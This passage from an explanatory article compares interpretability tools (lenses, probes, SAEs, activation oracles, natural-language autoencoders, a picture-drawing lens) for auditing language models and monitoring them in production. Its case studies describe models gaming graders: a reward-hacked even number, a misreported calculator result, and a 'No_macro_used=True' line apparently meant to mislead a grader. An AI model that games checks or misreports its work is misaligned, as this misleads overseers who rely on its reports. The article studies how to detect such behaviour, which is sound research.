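| It reports 491 after a rigged calculator returns 492 | 4 | About equal |
| It keeps working out 24 but answers 48 | 3 | About equal |
| It answers an English message in Russian | 3 | 6.0 against 9.9 |
| Asked for an odd number, it gives a rewarded even one | 3 | 4.5 against 10.0 |

The lens also modestly outperformed the SAE features on four claims and did worse on one.

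In the last transcript, the prompt contains a reward function that rewards even numbers. The user asks for a random odd number, and the model answers 42. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the task intends. One claim concerned whether the model registered that its answer achieved a hidden goal, and whether it suspected an evaluation. The lens gave "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the investigator found only "weak, ambiguous evidence" in them. The words fit the claim, but they don't connect the reward to the answer or to a test.

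That claim can't explain the whole gap, because each claim is worth only 10 points. The lens averaged 4.5 over three claims, so it lost 16.5 of 30 points.

In the Russian case, a user writes in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. and being unable to sleep. One claim was that the model already represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". The lens lists at those positions contained no specifically Russian words, so the investigator judged the claim false.

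The vocabulary is probably not the problem here, since "Russian" is a common word. The concept may have ranked just below the top 25, or appeared at a layer the investigator wasn't shown. Gurnee and colleagues gave it only layer 71, to match the NLA, although their instructions advised trusting ideas that appear at several layers. The claim itself may also be wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found independent support for part of it. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They also found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, which would teach a model to guess a user's "real" language. But the message contains more text after "vodka", so the champagne test doesn't establish when the model made its guess, and the claim about timing depends mainly on the NLA.

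### When one tool writes the answer key

This comparison favours the NLA because it leaves out anything that the lens reveals and the NLA misses. Suppose there are 30 true facts about a model's internal state, and the lens and the NLA each reveal 18 of them, with 12 in common. On a test built from the NLA's 18 facts, the NLA can score 18 and the lens only 12. A test built from the lens's facts would reverse the scores.

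The near-ties are also hard to interpret because the investigator read the transcripts and could have guessed some answers from them. For example, a reader who sees a couplet about a carrot end in "rabbit" can guess that the model planned the rhyme. All three conditions included a readout, so the scores don't show how well the investigator would have done without one.

Newer lenses might narrow the gap. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that their J++ lens shows intermediate steps more reliably than the original Jacobian lens. Its learned weights mostly discard clusters of activations that give poor readouts, and a filter removes spurious words. This could help when "Russian" is missing from the list, but even with a cleaner list, the investigator would still have to work out how "reward" relates to 42.

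### Probes for a chosen property

With a probe, the experimenter chooses the property, and the property needs no name in the vocabulary. The simplest kind takes labelled examples and finds the difference between two averages:

w = average activation with the property − average activation without it

The probe's score for a new activation h is the inner product ⟨w, h⟩. In the earlier toy example, the activations (3, 2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 1, −1) gave the same list, "deceive, user, model", although the model was deceiving the user in the first and the user was deceiving the model in the second. Averages over labelled examples of the two kinds would differ by (0, 0, 0, 2). With this difference as w, the probe would score the two activations 2 and −2, so the sign would show which one was the deceiver.

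The probe also learns other differences between the two labeled groups. Suppose every example of the model deceiving is an email, every example of the user deceiving is a chat, and a fifth number in the activations is 5 for emails and 0 for chats. The difference becomes (0, 0, 0, 2, 5). An email where the user deceives scores −2 + 25 = 23, while a chat where the model deceives scores 2. The probe separates its training examples perfectly, but it mainly detects emails.

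A probe can also detect information that the model does not use for the task in question, such as Alice's trait at the words about Bob. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. Such a signal can warn a monitor even if it plays no part in causing the cheating. The title makes the stronger claim that models "know" they are cheating. Evidence for that would include results from changing the signal and observing what the model then does or reports.

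Probes take little compute to run because each score is a single inner product. But a researcher would have had to suspect that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker before training a probe for it.

### Features without a fixed vocabulary

Like the J-space, an SAE rebuilds an activation from a few directions, but its directions come from patterns in the activations rather than from tokens. They can therefore capture things like the loop variable in a countdown, for which the lens gives unrelated words.

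In the calculator transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced how SAE features contributed to the model's answer. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the sum, before it called the tool. When the tool returned 492, an "ends in 92" feature also became active, but the model attended more strongly to its own earlier result and reported 491. The trace helps explain why the answer was 491 rather than 492, which a list containing both numbers would not do.

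Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by reading the passages that activate it most. At one minute per feature, labeling a million features would take a person about eight years of full-time work. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* therefore presents a pipeline in which language models write the explanations, along with five new techniques for scoring them. The auditor depends on two approximations, the feature and its label. A label based on the strongest activations may be wrong for weaker ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that SAEs have unpredictable gaps in coverage, so a concept may have no feature.

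Researchers can also skip the dictionary and use the model's own neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, chose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output, partly using Jacobian lens readouts. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

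### Asking questions about an activation

Patchscopes, a method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, uses the model to describe its own activation. The experimenter writes a new prompt, such as a request to describe x, and replaces the activation at "x" with the one under study. The model then continues the text. Because it can write several tokens, it can complete "black" to "blackmail", or state a relation that a list of words doesn't specify.

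The new prompt also influences the result. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *The Elephant in the Question* that this kind of decoding can reflect the model's expectations more than the activation it is meant to describe. For example, a prompt about a company email might lead the model to write about a meeting no matter which activation the experimenter inserts. Running the same prompt with activations from unrelated texts would show which parts of the answer stay the same.

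Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. *LatentQA* proposes one way to train them, which is to generate a set of activations with matching questions and answers, then fine-tune a language model to answer the questions from the activations. For instance, an activation might come from a conversation whose instructions assign the model a persona, so the correct answer to a question about the persona is known from the text.

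An auditor can ask an oracle who is deceiving whom, which a word list or an existing probe may not be able to show. But training an oracle requires cases in which researchers already know what the activation contains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the approach's central weakness. Researchers can get many such cases from the instructions and facts in a text, but very few from hidden intentions. The oracle must therefore generalise from questions about what a text says to questions about what a model intends, and its answer will be fluent whether or not it has generalised correctly. Its success can also depend on how the model acquired a trait, as with the quirks that distillation made harder to find.

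### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

NLAs need no questions with known answers. One model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. A second, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error, and teaches the reconstructor to reduce it further. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

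FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If the average squared distance of the activations from their mean is 0.5 and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which the reconstruction training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

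NLA descriptions can state how concepts are related. During the pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without macros, the small scripts that automate steps in a program. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA descriptions presented the line as a trick to mislead a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned. A word list might have contained "grader" and "trick", but the reader would have had to infer that the model was trying to trick the grader.

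Where a description appears also matters. In the calculator transcript, references to deception appeared only at the wrongly reported result, not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

### Invented details

Many of the specific claims in NLA descriptions are false. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, real royal annals that did not appear in the text. In the carrot poem, it quoted an opening line that did not exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the descriptions became more informative.

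Reconstruction does little to prevent such errors. A description that correctly says "Korean royal history" may already be enough to reconstruct most of the activation, and adding a plausible source hardly changes the result. When the researchers deleted individual claims, true ones mattered more to the reconstruction than false ones on average, but the difference was too noisy for checking single claims. It worked better to favor claims about a text's theme over claims about its details, and to favor claims that recurred at several nearby tokens, since both kinds were more often true.

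All these checks compare claims with the text. They can't establish how often an NLA is wrong about a model's suspicions or aims, because there is no text to check those claims against. The verbaliser also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it might share the habit of guessing a user's native language from faint cues. In the Russian case, it could then write "Russian" before the original model had made the same guess. But in five transcripts with different language switches, the descriptions named the eventual language far more often than any other foreign language, which is evidence against this explanation.

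To check whether the two models had developed a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to use mostly the descriptions' plain meaning.

Editing a description provides a causal test. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description of the carrot poem's first line break. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference:

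Δ = reconstruction(edited description) − reconstruction(original description)

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The steering succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

A second edit gives stronger evidence because it doesn't mention the output it is meant to change. In the task that rewarded even numbers, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description made the model give odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. The model therefore used the reward information in the description. This result doesn't confirm the other claim in the description, that the model suspected it was being evaluated.

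Larger tests give some idea of error rates. For one measure of evaluation awareness, the researchers took descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description treated the situation as a test. This flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. A model graded the descriptions and agreed with human graders on 97 per cent of 186 cases. That figure measures how well the model read the descriptions, so the descriptions themselves could still be wrong.

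The NLA was less successful when an agent had to conduct a whole audit. On the model with a hidden objective to please reward models, agents with NLAs found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and sometimes found it without access to the training data. In a critical commentary, Dubach (2026) puts their success rate without the data at 12 to 15 per cent and says a keyword search of the data finds the flaw in seconds. The Jacobian lens's result on the same model isn't directly comparable, because the people reading its lists already knew the objective.

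### Drawing a picture from an activation

Braun and colleagues developed the V-lens for models that generate images with the same network that processes text. It turns an activation into a picture by taking the activation at one token, rescaling it, and putting it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", which the model then uses to generate an image.

The rescaling makes an activation from layer ℓ look statistically like one from layer R, the layer where the experimenter inserts it:

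v = μ_R + s_R × Dx / ‖Dx‖, where x = h_ℓ − μ_ℓ

Here μ_ℓ and μ_R are the average activations at the two layers. D adjusts each coordinate to its usual spread at layer R, and s_R is the usual distance of layer R activations from μ_R. The method needs these statistics from ordinary text, but no labels or training.

When asked on which continent the biggest land animal lives, the models answer "Africa" without writing "elephant", but the V-lens draws an elephant from the token "animal". In a test of sixteen such questions, counting only those each model answered correctly, the pictures at the last word of the description showed the unnamed object for at least two thirds of the questions in all five models. At the same tokens and layers, the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses ranked the object in their top ten for at most four questions per model.

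The comparison favours the pictures, however, because Braun and colleagues chose each model's layer R for how well the model could draw from activations there. In three of the five models, R lies in the first third of the network, where word lists are often unreadable. In a fourth, it is layer 27 of 28, where lists tend to reflect the next output token. A fair comparison would let each method use its own best layers.

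A stricter test paired descriptions that end in the same word, such as an animal with a long trunk and a plant with a thick trunk. A pair succeeded only if both pictures showed the right object, and 2 to 8 of the 30 pairs did, depending on the model. The V-lens did better with words that have two meanings, such as a whiskered seal and a wax seal. It drew both meanings correctly for 12.5 to 15 of 20 words (half points come from averaging two sentence orders).

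It also misses things that a model evidently uses. Three of the models often correctly answered questions about what a pronoun referred to, but the picture from the pronoun showed the right object only 2 to 11 per cent of the time. After Braun and colleagues trained the activations with pictures as targets, this rose to between 86 and 94 per cent. A wrong picture from a model without this training is therefore weak evidence of what the model can work out.

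In these tests, which used concrete objects, AI judges had to name a picture's main subject. The method seems unlikely to extend to everything that word lists leave out. A picture of seven apples could stand for "seven" or for "apples", and the operation "add 7" has no obvious picture. A picture of someone whispering to a colleague could represent deception, gossip or a surprise party. Pictures can show some relations that a list can't, such as a red square beside a blue circle, but they have no standard way to express "not" or "earlier". The generator must also fill in a background and other details, whether or not the activation contains them.

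### Costs and weaknesses compared

The table compares the tools in the forms described above. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence so far, because no study has measured the risk of invention for all seven tools on the same cases.

| Tool | Cost | Labelled examples | Causal grounding | Risk of invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | One fit per model, then low | None | Average effects on output, plus swaps and ablation | Low, though words can mislead |
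| Probe | Very low once trained | Needed for each property | None without an intervention | No text, but may detect a stand-in |
| SAE | High to train and label, then moderate | None for training | Steering, ablation and tracing of contributions | Mainly in feature labels |
| Patchscopes | Text generation for each activation | None | Effect in a new prompt only | High |
| Activation oracle | Training, then text for each question | Questions with known answers | None without an intervention | High |
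| NLA | Training two large models, then text for each activation | None, apart from summaries to start | Steering with edited descriptions | High for details, lower for repeated themes |
| V-lens | Image generation for each activation | None | Effect in a new prompt only | High for visual details |

If an NLA description takes 200 tokens, describing every position in a 1,000-token transcript means generating 200,000 tokens. An auditor might therefore use a lens or a probe to find suspicious positions and an NLA to describe only those. This saves money, but the auditor gets no NLA description of the positions where the first tool found nothing.

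Combining tools helps most when they fail for different reasons. The template and oracle lenses, like NLAs, may miss some of the same things as the Jacobian lens, whereas a probe with good labels does not depend on words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs to generate hypotheses and slower methods to test them, as they did with the calculator transcript and the faulty training data.

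### Text-producing monitors in production

Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that can be useful within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has proved more tractable than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

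One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The need for internal monitors is therefore growing, but nobody yet has good figures for how often they fail. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. An internal monitor can be useful as a second line of defence even if it catches only some of what the written record leaves out, as long as developers do not relax their other checks because of it.
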